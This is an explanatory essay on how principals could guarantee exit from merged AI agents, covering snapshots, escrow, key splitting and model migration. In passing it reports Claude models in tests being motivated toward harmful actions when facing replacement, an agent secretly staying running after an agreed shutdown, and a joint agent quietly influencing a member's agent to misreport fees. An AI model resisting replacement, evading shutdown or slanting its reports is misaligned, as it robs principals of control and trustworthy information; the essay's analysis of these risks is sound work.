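# Escrowed snapshots, modular architectures and split keys as guarantees of exit from joint AI agents

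## What merging means for AI agents, and what leaving has to restore

An AI agent is a software system that pursues goals for a person or organisation, called its principal, with little supervision. It might manage money, negotiate with suppliers or write code. Principals whose agents do overlapping work can gain by merging them into one joint agent that acts for all the principals. Each member of a merger is a principal together with the agent they brought into it.

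Members may lose their independence by merging. Once a member's own agent is gone and the joint agent holds her money and passwords, she has to accept whatever terms the joint agent or the other members offer her later. An exit guarantee is a feature that members build in before they merge so that any of them can leave without the consent of the others or the joint agent. They can leave a copy of each agent with outside custodians, build the joint agent from parts that can be separated again, or divide the keys it needs to act so that any member can stop it. Nobody has yet observed a strong merger of AI agents, let alone an exit from one, so the evidence on these designs comes from components, such as modular language models and cryptography, and from human institutions that people can leave.

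### Why merging might beat trading

The case for merging AIs goes back to the computer engineer Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008), which starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things the other does not. Merging removes some of these costs, but for as long as the merged company exists, it also has agency costs, meaning roughly what owners lose because managers and staff have interests of their own.

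Two AIs, Dai argued, could avoid both kinds of cost. They would build a third AI and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Its utility function, the numerical score that it gives to outcomes and tries to make as high as possible, would be a weighted average of theirs:

$$U_{\text{joint}} = w_1 U_1 + w_2 U_2, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

The new AI would have no interests beyond the ones its makers gave it, so nobody would need to keep watching it. Each of the original AIs would have to check only once, during construction, that the new one will optimise the agreed function. Dai thought this much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. If he was right, a single inspection would replace endless bargaining and enforcement. He suggested that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton, one agent that decides everything.

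Later writers called a version of this deal between rivals a "values handshake". For example, two AIs might want the same resources and agree that one of them would have a 60 percent chance of winning a fight over them. Instead of fighting, they rewrite themselves into a common successor that weights their goals 60 to 40. The successor can put each resource to its best use without any trade, and it deals with third parties as a single bloc. The weights reflect the two AIs' relative strength at the time of the merger.

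Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) makes a more cautious claim, that AIs will probably coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than humans can, and gives merging as one example of how. Dai worried about two consequences. The first is that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use law among themselves. Dai raised this in answer to the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued that people could live safely among far more capable machines if both relied on the same law to keep the peace. The second, which bears directly on exit, is that an AI that lets a human shut it down or change it could seemingly not merge with one that doesn't, or that does so on different terms.

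An exit guarantee is a retained power of much the same sort. If Dai is right, agents whose principals insist on a way out will find fewer partners than other agents, and groups that merge irrevocably may outcompete groups that allow exit. So it matters a good deal how much an exit guarantee reduces the gain from merging.

### A merger without a way back

Dai's 2008 proposal contains no procedure for separating again. In a sketch from a later forum discussion, the two AIs bargain over a design for the joint AI, build it in a place they both monitor, gradually transfer all resources to it, and then both shut down, so neither is left to withdraw from the merger.

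Another participant objected that either AI might secretly stay running after the planned simultaneous shutdown. A surviving original is a form of cheating for the parties to this merger, but it is about the most useful thing a principal who may later want out could have. An exit guarantee that preserves an original therefore has to be a term of the deal that everyone knows about and takes into account when bargaining.

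The same literature does include a way to protect the parties as they merge. The makers can program the joint AI so that, if one party fails to hand over its resources, the joint AI acts exactly as the other party would have acted alone. Neither party then risks anything by transferring first. But this protection ends when the transfer is complete, which is when the parties start to depend on the joint AI.

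In the idealised theory, an agent has little reason to leave if the weights are right on the day of the merger and the joint AI sticks to them. Dai himself found a problem with this within two months. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) imagines one AI that gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60 percent of the universe becomes paperclips, and another that wants 60 percent staples. A successor with a weighted average of these goals would pursue whichever one had the better chance of success, even if the difference were tiny. The AI with the worse chance can foresee this, so it refuses to merge. It would accept something like a coin toss between the goals, but an agent that maximises expected utility in the standard way cannot prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results.

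His other example is about conflicting beliefs. Two AIs find a safe, and trying a combination costs a dollar. Each values the contents at 3 and the best other use of the dollar at 2, and each is 90 percent sure of a different combination. If they stay separate, each tries its own guess and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A merged AI that averages their beliefs gives each guess a probability of 45 percent. It expects only 1.35 from trying either one, which is less than 2, so it leaves the safe alone.

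Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, worked out what a joint agent should do when its principals disagree about the facts. They asked for a Pareto-optimal policy, one that nobody can improve for one principal without making it worse for another, where each principal judges by their own beliefs. In their example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half a cake 20, and no cake 0. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. A robot that gives their utilities equal, fixed weights splits the cake whatever its colour, so each of them gets 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Any robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities leaves at least one of them expecting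 less than 27.

The optimal robot must shift its weights as it learns, multiplying each principal's weight by the probability that principal assigned to what the robot then observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, observing a red cake moves the ratio to nine to one in Alice's favour. Over many observations, a principal whose predictions keep failing loses more and more weight in the joint agent's decisions, because the agent is working as agreed.

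So Bob can have agreed to excellent terms and still want to leave a few years later. But it would be a mistake to design his exit to make up his losses. If Bob could leave with half the cake after seeing that it was red, and Alice could do the same if it was green, both would be back at 20, and the bet that was worth 27 to each of them could never have been made. The coin toss between paperclips and staples fails in the same way if the loser may undo it. Leaving should restore a member's ability to act alone, but need not return her to the position she held before the merger.

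Members can also find out that they never wanted quite the same thing. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) gives an example that involves human minds running as software but also applies to AI agents. Two minds merge because both want to promote communism. After studying the subject together, they discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist, and they may then wish to split. No check when the joint agent was built would have caught this, because neither of them knew it yet.

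### Doubts about whether AIs will merge

All of this assumes that AIs can merge in Dai's sense. Today's AIs cannot, because nobody can combine two of them into a third that demonstrably serves a weighted average of their goals. Some critics add that the ability to coordinate will grow gradually, so people would see AI agents coordinating more closely and have time to pull back if they disliked the result.

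A deeper doubt is that an AI built on a neural network may never have a utility function that anybody can write down, and any goals it has may be spread through the network in a form that nobody can read. One sceptic compared AIs inspecting each other's source code to humans trying to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. Defenders of the merger argument reply that the AIs need no formula. They could isolate the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes and optimise a successor for a weighted average of the outputs, or they could negotiate a successor with compromise values. AIs that could do this would have an advantage over AIs that could not. That is possible, but it is a conjecture about future systems, and it depends on a much better understanding of neural networks than anyone has now.

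Even when its goals are explicit, an agent that expects to merge has a reason to misstate them, or even change them, to bargain from a stronger position. Dai's single check establishes that the joint AI optimises the agreed function, but not that this function matches what the principals originally cared about.

These doubts count strongly against a complete merger in the near future, but much less against looser mergers, which need no weighted average. Principals may prefer looser mergers anyway. Countries tolerate a lot of inefficiency from divided government because they do not trust any one ruler to keep taking everybody's interests into account once he has full power, and the principals of AI agents have the same reason to keep some power themselves.

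### Three degrees of merger

Sotala and Valpola described a range from minds that share all their information and thought processes to minds that exchange information only occasionally. For AI agents, it is useful to distinguish three degrees of merging, because what a member can take with it when it leaves is different in each.

The closest form of merger is Dai's proposal, in which a single successor agent replaces the original agents. The successor need not contain any part that corresponds to Ana's agent or Ben's. A member can leave with a working agent only if somebody kept a copy of hers from before the merger, or if she can get a new one elsewhere.

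A somewhat looser arrangement is one model with joined parts, in which each member contributes a part to a common neural network. Whether a member can leave depends on whether her part still works once removed, and on whether the others can carry on without it. Sotala and Valpola suggested that if surgeons joined two brains and later cut the connection, the result might be two minds again, neither with access to what the other knows. They inferred this from patients in whom surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain, so it is only an analogy for artificial networks.

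In the loosest form of merging, the agents stay separate but put themselves under shared control. Each keeps its own memory and goals, and they act together through a common procedure or jointly held keys. Leaving is easiest in this form because every member still has an agent, but the members have to do some of the bargaining that Dai wanted to avoid.

### What an exit has to give back

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each have an AI agent that manages money for them, and they pool 50, 30 and 20 units. If their agents worked separately, they would earn 10 units a year in total, split in proportion to their stakes, so Ana would make 5, Ben 3 and Chloe 2. If the agents fully merged, they would earn 15 in total, so the surplus from merging is 5 units a year.

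Suppose Chloe has no way out and the joint agent, or a coalition of Ana and Ben, starts to treat her badly. If she refuses their terms, she has no agent, no capital and no income, so she will accept almost anything. With a working exit, she can go back to earning about 2 units a year, provided she gets her stake back intact. The guarantee helps her even if she never uses it, because the others have to offer her at least what she could get by leaving if they want her to stay.

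To be in that position, Chloe needs three things back. The first is a working agent that acts for her alone and manages her money as well as before. The second is her assets, and if the pool has grown or shrunk, her share has to be decided separately. The third is authority, meaning the accounts, credentials, licences and signing powers through which an agent acts. The joint agent also has to lose these, or it can keep making commitments in her name after she leaves. Commitments made before her exit need a rule as well. Sotala and Valpola asked what happens when a merged mind signs a contract and then splits in two, and left the question open. If the joint agent signs a three-year lease and Chloe leaves after one year, someone must owe the remaining two years' rent, and the members should agree who before they merge.

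Information that the members have already shared cannot be recalled.

Four tests show how good an exit guarantee is.

1. Completeness. Chloe should get back her agent, her assets and her authority. If she recovers 20 units and has no agent able to manage them, she has not got back to where she can earn her 2 units a year.
2. Independence from others' consent. Neither Ana, nor Ben, nor the joint agent should be able to block her. A formal right is not enough if the joint agent runs the servers on which her exit depends.
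3. Speed. If leaving takes six months in which she earns nothing, Chloe loses a unit of income. Perhaps more seriously, a joint agent that knows she is going has half a year in which to act against her.
4. Cost while the merger lasts. Suppose that keeping the exit open lowers the joint agent's earnings from 15 units to 13. The guarantee then uses up 2 of the 5 units of surplus every year, whether or not anybody ever leaves. If it cost the full 5, the three of them would do just as well to stay apart.

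## Copying an agent before the merger, and how the copy ages

The most direct way to give Chloe a working agent after she leaves is to copy hers before it is merged into the joint agent. A snapshot is a copy of an agent's complete state at one moment, which can be used to restart the agent. Snapshots are useful even in looser mergers, where her agent survives, because working closely with other agents may change it in ways she dislikes.

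Copying an agent is harder than backing up a laptop. An agent usually runs across several computers, some owned by other companies, and the people it deals with will keep interacting with it while it is being copied.

### What has to go into the snapshot

Most AI agents today consist of a language model with ordinary software and data around it. The model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. They are easy to copy, although 31 billion weights, at two bytes each, take up 62 gigabytes. The weights stay the same while the agent works, unless someone trains the model further, so Chloe has to store them only once. She can do this herself if the developer has published them. If her agent sends its queries to a model on a company's servers, she can only write down which version it used and hope the company keeps it.

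The agent's memory holds information from its work, such as past conversations, research and notes about the people it deals with. Its instructions describe its role and the rules it must follow. Chloe's preferences may be in either place, for example as a note that she won't buy tobacco shares. But if someone trained the model on her past decisions, some of her preferences exist only in the altered weights.

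Tool state covers the programs the agent uses, their files and settings, and whatever is running at the moment of copying. The agent also has credentials, the passwords and keys that let it into Chloe's accounts. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) allows a snapshot to refer to credentials without containing them, so that the restored agent gets its keys from a store on its new computer. This seems right for an exit, because a copy full of live passwords would be worth stealing, and many of the passwords would have expired by the time Chloe needed them. She would do better with a list of her accounts and of who can issue new keys.

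Unfinished obligations are the easiest thing to leave out of a snapshot, because other parties hold half of the record. If the agent has ordered something and not yet paid for it, or promised a supplier an answer by Friday, the snapshot has to include that.

Existing tools save only some of this. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 systems that checkpoint agents, or save their state at intervals so that they can resume after a fault. Some, such as LangGraph, save the conversation and the task's progress but not the files the agent has been editing. Coding agents such as Hermes and Cline save the project's files but not running programs. E2B saves a whole virtual machine, including its memory and running programs. None of them can restore a mailbox or a bank account.

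These tools are designed for recovering from recent mistakes. By default, Hermes keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project and skips files larger than 10 megabytes. If Chloe relied on it for her exit, new checkpoints would soon replace the one from before the merger.

### Why the parts have to match

Wu and colleagues describe a coding agent that removes malicious code from a project, scans the cleaned files and records that they passed. After something goes wrong, the system restores the files from before the cleaning but keeps the agent's later memory, so the agent releases the malicious code as verified. The files and the memory are both genuine, but they come from different moments.

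The same thing can happen with money. Suppose Chloe's agent has a trading program holding 20 units and a savings program holding none, and the trading program sends 5 units to the savings program. If someone copies the trading program before the transfer and the savings program after the money arrives, the snapshot shows 20 + 5 = 25 units. If they copy the savings program before the money arrives and the trading program after it has left, the snapshot shows only 15.

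In *Distributed Snapshots*, Chandy and Lamport (1985) showed how to record a consistent state across computers that share no clock and cannot all stop at once. They compared the problem to photographing a sky full of migrating birds that is too wide for one picture. The photographers have to take several pictures at slightly different times, without disturbing the birds, and combine them into one that makes sense.

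In their method, any program can start the snapshot by recording its own state. Before it sends anything else, it sends a special message called a marker to every program it can send messages to. A program that receives a marker and has not yet recorded its state does so at once, then sends out markers in the same way. If it has already recorded its state, it adds to the snapshot any messages that were in transit from the marker's sender, which are those that arrived after it recorded its state and before the marker.

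If the trading program records its 20 units, sends the marker and only then sends the 5 units, the marker arrives first. Savings therefore records 0 before the money arrives, and the total is 20. If the trading program instead sends the 5 units before recording its state, it records 15 and then sends the marker. If savings has already recorded 0, the 5 units arrive after that recording but before the marker, so savings lists them as money in transit, and the total is 15 + 0 + 5 = 20. The snapshot may show a combination that never existed at any one instant, but the system could have reached it.

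The method works only if messages arrive in the order they were sent and every program follows the rules. Chloe's bank won't send her agent markers, so somebody still has to check the snapshot against the bank's records.

Before a merger, the easier way to copy an agent is to stop it first. In Zhao and Zhao's procedure for moving an agent, the agent stops accepting new work and finishes or cancels its current work before it is copied. An afternoon's pause is a minor inconvenience for a copy made only once. Chandy and Lamport's method becomes more useful after the merger, when Chloe wants a fresh copy and the others won't stop the whole system for her.

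### Saving is quick, restarting is delicate

Saving an agent's working environment already causes little delay. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) measured this delay on software repair tasks, where an agent often has to back out of a failed attempt. They tested two existing systems, E2B and CubeSandbox, and their own, which records only what has changed since the last save. Between steps, on average, about 12 percent of running programs' memory and about 0.005 percent of the files changed.

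| System | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |

DeltaBox saves files and running programs as a matched pair, and restores the files before restarting the programs. Otherwise, a restarted program's memory could refer to files that no longer exist. DeltaBox's timings cover an agent's files and programs on a machine that is still running, and exclude the language model's weights. Starting everything elsewhere a year later would take far longer, and nobody has measured how long.

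Restarting correctly is the harder part. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested how five widely used agent frameworks handle already completed work when they resume, and no two behaved alike. CrewAI repeated completed actions, contrary to its documentation. LangGraph avoided repeats after a planned pause but not after a crash, and pydantic-graph could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step. In another test, several processes resumed the same task, which was paused awaiting a person's approval, and in most trials every process carried out the approved action. If Chloe's helpers started two copies of her agent from one snapshot, both could pay the same bill after a single approval from her.

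*ACRFence* (2026) describes one remedy, a system that logs every irreversible action an agent takes through its tools. After a restore, a language model compares each new action with the log. If the agent is about to repeat a payment, the system returns the old result without paying again. If the new action differs in substance, for example by sending the money to someone else, the system blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the work. The system also warns the agent before it reuses a spent credential.

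An exit needs more than this, because the joint agent has been acting for Chloe since the merger. Suppose the snapshot lists an invoice as unpaid, but the joint agent paid it eleven months ago. A log of the old agent's own actions would not include the payment. So the members need a log of what the joint agent does on each member's behalf, stored where the joint agent cannot edit it.

Chloe may also find two agents acting for her at once. Zhao and Zhao address this by numbering each authorised run of an agent. The number goes up when the agent moves, and services that follow the scheme refuse requests with the old number. Zhao and Zhao acknowledge that this does not stop a copy that ignores the scheme and has its own working credentials. A joint agent that still holds Chloe's passwords could be such a copy, and then she needs her bank to cancel them.

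### Showing that the stored copy is intact

Chloe may leave the snapshot with a custodian for years. She needs to be able to prove that the snapshot she gets back is the one she handed over, and she would like to find out about any damage before she needs to use it.

A cryptographic hash lets the members prove that a restored snapshot is the one they agreed on. It is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. On the day of the merger, all the members compute the hash of Chloe's snapshot and sign it. If Ana later claims that Chloe has restored a different, more aggressive agent, anyone can compute the hash of the restored snapshot and compare it with the signed one. A match shows that the agent is the same, but not that it was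 any good.

A hash is less useful for regular checks. A custodian who has deleted the file can still repeat the hash, and Chloe would have to download the whole file to recompute it. She needs a proof of retrievability, which Juels and Kaliski (2007) defined in *PORs*. This is a short exchange in which the custodian shows that it still has enough data to return the entire file.

Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, built a closely related check that uses random samples. Chloe divides the file into blocks, uses a secret key to compute a small tag for each one, and gives the blocks and tags to the custodian. Later she names some blocks at random. The custodian combines those blocks and their tags into one short answer, which she can check with her key, without the file. The custodian cannot produce a valid answer if it lacks any of the blocks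 she named. The question and the answer are each slightly longer than a thousand bits, and she can ask as often as she likes.

Suppose the file has 10,000 blocks and 1 percent of them are corrupt. A random check misses the damage with probability 0.99, so 460 checks all miss it with probability 0.99⁴⁶⁰, which is just under 1 percent. The chance of finding at least one bad block is therefore

$$1 - 0.99^{460} \approx 0.99.$$

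The number of checks hardly depends on the size of the file. If the file were a thousand times larger and 1 percent of its blocks were corrupt, 460 checks would still be enough.

Smaller damage is harder to find. If only 0.1 percent of the blocks are bad, 460 checks find one about 37 percent of the time. Twelve monthly rounds, each with a new random selection, would raise the chance of finding one to over 99 percent. A single bad block among 10,000 has less than a 5 percent chance of turning up in any one round, but Ateniese and colleagues point out that one wrong bit can ruin an encrypted file.

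They add an error-correcting code, which is extra data from which Chloe can rebuild missing blocks. If the code can repair the loss of any 1 percent of the blocks, a custodian can do lasting harm only by damaging more than that, and the random checks will almost certainly detect that much damage. The custodian must also be unable to tell which blocks protect one another, or it could concentrate the damage on one group. With reasonable settings, this combination cut the risk of undetected, irreparable damage from about one in a hundred to about one in ten billion.

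These checks concern stored data. An intact snapshot may still fail to start, and members can find that out only by rehearsing a restoration.

### How a perfect copy loses value

A stored agent keeps its abilities, so one that could manage 20 units well on the day of the merger can in principle still do so a year later. But the agents around it improve quickly. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tracks their task horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that they complete half the time. It also tracks a stricter version that requires 80 percent success. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that the stricter measure doubles about every four months (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, May 2026).

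At that rate the horizon doubles three times a year, so a year-old agent can handle tasks one eighth as long as a new one can. If new agents can complete tasks of 16 hours, or two working days, the copy can complete tasks of two hours. After two years the factor is 64. These factors depend heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which makes the yearly factor about 17, while the slower trend of about seven months since 2019 makes it a little over 3. These figures come mostly from software tasks, and managing a small portfolio may not require long horizons.

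How much this hurts Chloe depends on what her agent does. If it pays bills and rebalances a few funds, it may do nearly as well as before. If it trades or negotiates against other people's agents, its income depends on how it compares with them, and the 2 units a year it used to earn could fall to zero. More capable opponents may also be able to deceive it more easily.

As the copy ages, a party's bargaining position weakens even if she never leaves the joint agent, because she could earn less and less on her own. The others can then gradually give her worse terms without breaking any promise.

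An old copy also has more ordinary problems. Its passwords expire, suppliers change their software, and its knowledge of the world is a year out of date. If the agent relied on a company's model, the company may have withdrawn that model.

### Moving the memory to a newer model

Chloe could load her agent's memory, instructions and preferences into a newer model that anybody can buy, instead of going back to the old one. Zhao and Zhao would count the result as the same agent, because they define an agent by its identity, its memory (including unfinished work) and its own software, and treat the language model and the computer it runs on as replaceable. They moved a working agent to another computer, and also from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude, and its memory and list of past tasks survived. They say this does not show that the agent behaves as it did before.

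*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) tested two small language models, a Llama and a Qwen, on 48 invented histories, with 160 questions about each. The answers were random codes, so neither model could have known them from training. In one condition, one model took notes on the history, and either that model or the other later answered from them. Qwen answered 47 percent of the questions correctly from its own notes and 34 percent from Llama's. Llama answered 38 percent correctly from its own notes and 48 percent from Qwen's.

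About 80 percent of the loss with notes arose when the model wrote them, because it left facts out or garbled them, and a better reader cannot recover a missing fact. When the models instead filled in a fixed form, with set fields for each kind of fact, it made almost no difference which model filled it in. That result slightly overstates how well fixed forms work, since Goyal and Ray designed the form around the events in their histories. A real agent will learn things about Chloe that no one thought to make a field for.

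They also tried to repair the notes for a new reader, but rewriting the existing notes alone never brought the reader back to 90 percent of the accuracy it had with its own notes. With the original history, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases, at a median cost of about 76 cents. Llama never reached it, because it hit its output limit before finishing. A snapshot that contains only an agent's summaries may therefore be impossible to repair, so Chloe should also store the full history, although that means storing more private information.

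Chloe's agent should remember the facts and also make the decisions she would want. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same description of a rule-abiding assistant and the same three memories of resisting pressure to cut corners. The models then faced workplace scenarios from 12 regulated fields in which someone challenged their decision. Gemma still followed the rules in 97.1 percent of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5 percent and GLM in 93.8 percent.

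For two of the three swaps, the difference was larger than chance would easily explain, though only barely for the swap between Gemma and DeepSeek. The gaps are small, but the description and memories raised Gemma's score by 5.8 points and made no clear difference to the other two, so the same files can shape one model and have little effect on another. Telling the model that its values had not changed made no measurable difference.

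All three models had professed strong commitment to the rules in every run before they saw a scenario. So Chloe will learn little by asking the new version whether it still shares her priorities. She needs a record of what her old agent did in past cases, so she can give the new one the same cases and compare.

She can buy a newer, better model, so the old weights matter less for most purposes. The full history, the records of her obligations, her instructions and a good sample of her old agent's decisions are most worth preserving, because she can't buy them. The weights are still essential if they contain preferences she never wrote down. Otherwise they are useful as a fallback and for checking what the old agent would have done in cases the sample doesn't cover.

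### What developers already preserve

At least one large developer keeps old weights as a matter of policy. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all publicly released models, and of all models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Haggstrom quotes this central promise in *On model weight preservation*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called it more than he had seen from any other AI lab.

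Some of the company's reasons are familiar, such as the harm to users who value a particular model. Another is safety. In tests, some Claude models were motivated to take harmful actions when they faced replacement by a newer version and had no other recourse. Similarly, an agent about to be replaced by a joint agent may resist less if its principal is keeping a copy, though nobody has tested this.

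The promise is of limited use to someone in Chloe's position, because preserving a model's weights doesn't let her run it. When Anthropic retires a model, it normally keeps the weights but ends public access, as The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* explains. Claude Opus 3, the first model to go through the full process, was an exception because paying users could still use it after it retired on 5 January 2026. Anthropic says it withdraws models because the cost of keeping them available grows roughly in proportion to their number. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point, but this doesn't entitle Chloe to access.

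The promise also lasts only as long as Anthropic does, and it covers the company's models, not the memory and instructions of an agent that somebody built on one. If her exit depends on a particular closed model, she would need a contract requiring the developer to run it for her or release it under stated conditions. If she uses an open-weight model, she can include the weights in the snapshot and doesn't need a commitment from the developer.

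### How often to make a new copy

A snapshot from before the merger contains nothing that happened afterwards. If Chloe's agent still exists inside a looser merger, she can copy it again. If a single successor has replaced it, she can still update the stored records of her affairs. Each update takes time, so she has to decide how often it is worth doing.

Computer operators faced the same question with long calculations that sometimes crashed. Let $C$ be the time that a copy costs, $M$ the average time until the crash (or, for Chloe, the exit) and $T$ the time between copies. Copying uses up a fraction $C/T$ of the time. An exit at a random moment comes on average halfway between two copies, so it loses about $T/2$ of recent work, and spread over the whole period this is a fraction $T/2M$. The total cost per hour is

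$$\frac{C}{T} + \frac{T}{2M}.$$

Copying more often reduces the loss at exit but increases the cost of copying. The total is lowest where its derivative is zero, so that $C/T^2 = 1/(2M)$, and therefore

$$T = \sqrt{2CM}.$$

Young derived this formula in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974) by dropping small terms from a fuller model of random failures, and engineers have used it ever since. For a computer that took 15 seconds to save its state and failed about every 14.7 hours, he got an interval of 21 minutes between saves.

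If making a copy takes Chloe's agent 1 hour and she expects to stay for about 10,000 hours (nearly 14 months), the best interval between copies is √20,000, or about 141 hours, which is roughly six days. Copying and expected losses then each take up about 0.7 percent of the time.

Nobody knows in advance when a member will want to leave, but a poor estimate of $M$ does little harm. If $M$ is four times as long as she thought, the right interval only doubles, so she has copied twice as often as necessary. That raises the total overhead from 1.4 to about 1.8 percent.

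An hour is also a cautious figure for $C$, which counts only the time that copying holds up work. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) notes that large computer systems save their state in the background over several minutes, while work stops for only seconds. If copying held up Chloe's agent for one minute, the best interval would be about 18 hours.

Young assumed that operators notice a failure more or less when it happens, so the latest copy is always good. This assumption matters more than the exact value of $C$, because in a merger the trouble may start long before anyone sees it. Suppose that in the third month the joint agent begins to influence Chloe's agent, which then reports the fees as reasonable and the alternatives as poor. The influence might be deliberate, or it might just come from the two agents reading each other's notes every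 day. Chloe becomes suspicious in the tenth month. If she has kept only her latest copy, it contains seven months of influence, and if she has kept only the original, she loses everything her agent learned in ten months.

She should keep both the pre-merger copy and a recent one, along with some in between. Copying every 141 hours produces about 70 copies over 10,000 hours, but she need not store them all. She could keep those that are roughly 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 intervals old. Then, whenever the influence began, she would have a clean copy at most about twice as old as the influence, or else the pre-merger copy. This takes modest storage because the weights need copying only when they change. She should make the pre-merger copy before the agents start exchanging data, since influence could begin during the negotiations.

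Chloe can find out when her agent changed by giving copies of different ages the same decisions and seeing where their answers diverge. Some differences will come from legitimate learning, and she or someone she trusts will have to judge which ones do. She can then restart the latest copy she trusts and update it from records the joint agent did not write, such as bank statements, signed contracts and letters from suppliers. She can also give it the joint agent's summaries of the months since that copy was made, as claims to check rather than as memories.

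## Keeping the copy in escrow

Chloe could keep the snapshot on a drive in her desk, so nobody could refuse to give it back to her. But Ana and Ben would have to trust her not to run it.

### Why a private backup is not enough

An agent running secretly outside the merger could trade against the pool. If Chloe also keeps the copy up to date, the copy will know much about the joint agent's plans. Ana and Ben could have secret copies too, so the joint agent would have to treat all its members as possible competitors, and some of the gain from merging would be lost.

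Giving Chloe's copy to Ana, Ben or the joint agent would be worse for her, because she would have to get it back from the parties she wanted to leave. Escrow avoids both problems because outside custodians hold the copy, or the key to it, and release it only when a stated condition is met.

Software companies and their customers have long used escrow. A customer may depend on a program whose source code, the version that programmers can read and repair, belongs to a supplier that could go bankrupt. The supplier doesn't want to give every customer the code, so a third party holds a copy and releases it if the supplier fails. EscrowTech's *Understanding Software Escrows* (2022), a brochure from a company that sells the service, argues that once many customers have copies, even confidentiality agreements can't reliably keep the code from competitors. In a merger, by contrast, Chloe both deposits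 the copy and wants it released, while the other members have reason to fear its release.

Even with escrow, the members can't prove that Chloe has no other copy, because copying a file leaves no reliable trace. They can make a secret copy less useful by moving her accounts to the joint agent, so that the copy has no money and no authority. They can also take the snapshot on a computer that all of them have inspected, and wipe the old machines afterwards. But Chloe may have made a backup the week before. Escrow gives her a legitimate copy, so she has no good reason to keep a secret one, and the others can reasonably insist on a penalty if they find one.

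### From snapshot to release

The procedure has five steps.

1. On the inspected computer, a program picks a random key and encrypts the snapshot with it. A key of 256 bits is enough for a file of any size.
2. The program divides the key into shares, gives one to each custodian and deletes the key.
3. The members sign and publish a commitment, which fixes what they deposited without revealing it. It consists of the hashes of the snapshot and the encrypted file, and some numbers for checking the shares.
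4. They sign a release condition, which names who may ask for the shares, how that person proves her identity and how long the custodians may take.
5. When Chloe meets the condition, the custodians send her their shares. She rebuilds the key, decrypts the file and compares its hash with the published one.

The encrypted file is useless without the key, so Chloe or anyone else willing to store it can keep it. Each custodian needs to look after only a short number. The first two steps are the riskiest, because the key and the snapshot are both on one machine. If Chloe ran that machine alone, she could write the key down.

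### Dividing a key into shares

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock their documents in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys, so Shamir used a polynomial instead.

Two points determine a straight line, and three points determine a parabola. Suppose any three of five custodians should be able to rebuild the secret number 7. The program makes 7 the constant term of a parabola and picks the other two coefficients at random, say 3 and 2:

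$$f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x^2$$

Custodian 1 gets $f(1) = 12$, custodian 2 gets $f(2) = 21$, and the next three get 34, 51 and 72. In practice, the program divides every result by a prime number and keeps only the remainder. With the prime 23, the shares become 12, 21, 11, 5 and 3.

Any three shares fix the parabola and therefore the secret, $f(0)$. For the first three custodians, the formula works out as

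$$f(0) = 3f(1) - 3f(2) + f(3) = 36 - 63 + 11 = -16,$$

and adding 23 gives 7.

Suppose custodians 1 and 2 conspire. They know that the secret is 36 − 63 plus the third share. That share could be any number from 0 to 22, and each gives a different secret, so all 23 secrets remain equally likely. More computing power wouldn't help them, which matters if the joint agent is much better at breaking codes than anyone today. A real key needs a much larger prime, but each share is still only about as long as the key.

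### Losing the key or leaking it

A custodian may lose its share, go out of business or refuse to answer. Suppose each of five custodians fails in one of these ways with probability 5 percent, independently of the others. If Chloe needs three shares, she loses the key only when at least three custodians fail:

$$10(0.05)^3(0.95)^2 + 5(0.05)^4(0.95) + (0.05)^5 \approx 0.0012.$$

That is about 0.12 percent. If she needs all five, the probability that at least one fails is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23 percent.

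Low thresholds have the opposite weakness. Suppose each custodian also has a 5 percent chance of being corrupt, meaning it would give its share to someone with no right to it.

| Shares needed | Chance of losing the key | Chance that corrupt custodians can rebuild it | Refusals that block release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% | 3 |
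| 4 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% | 1 |

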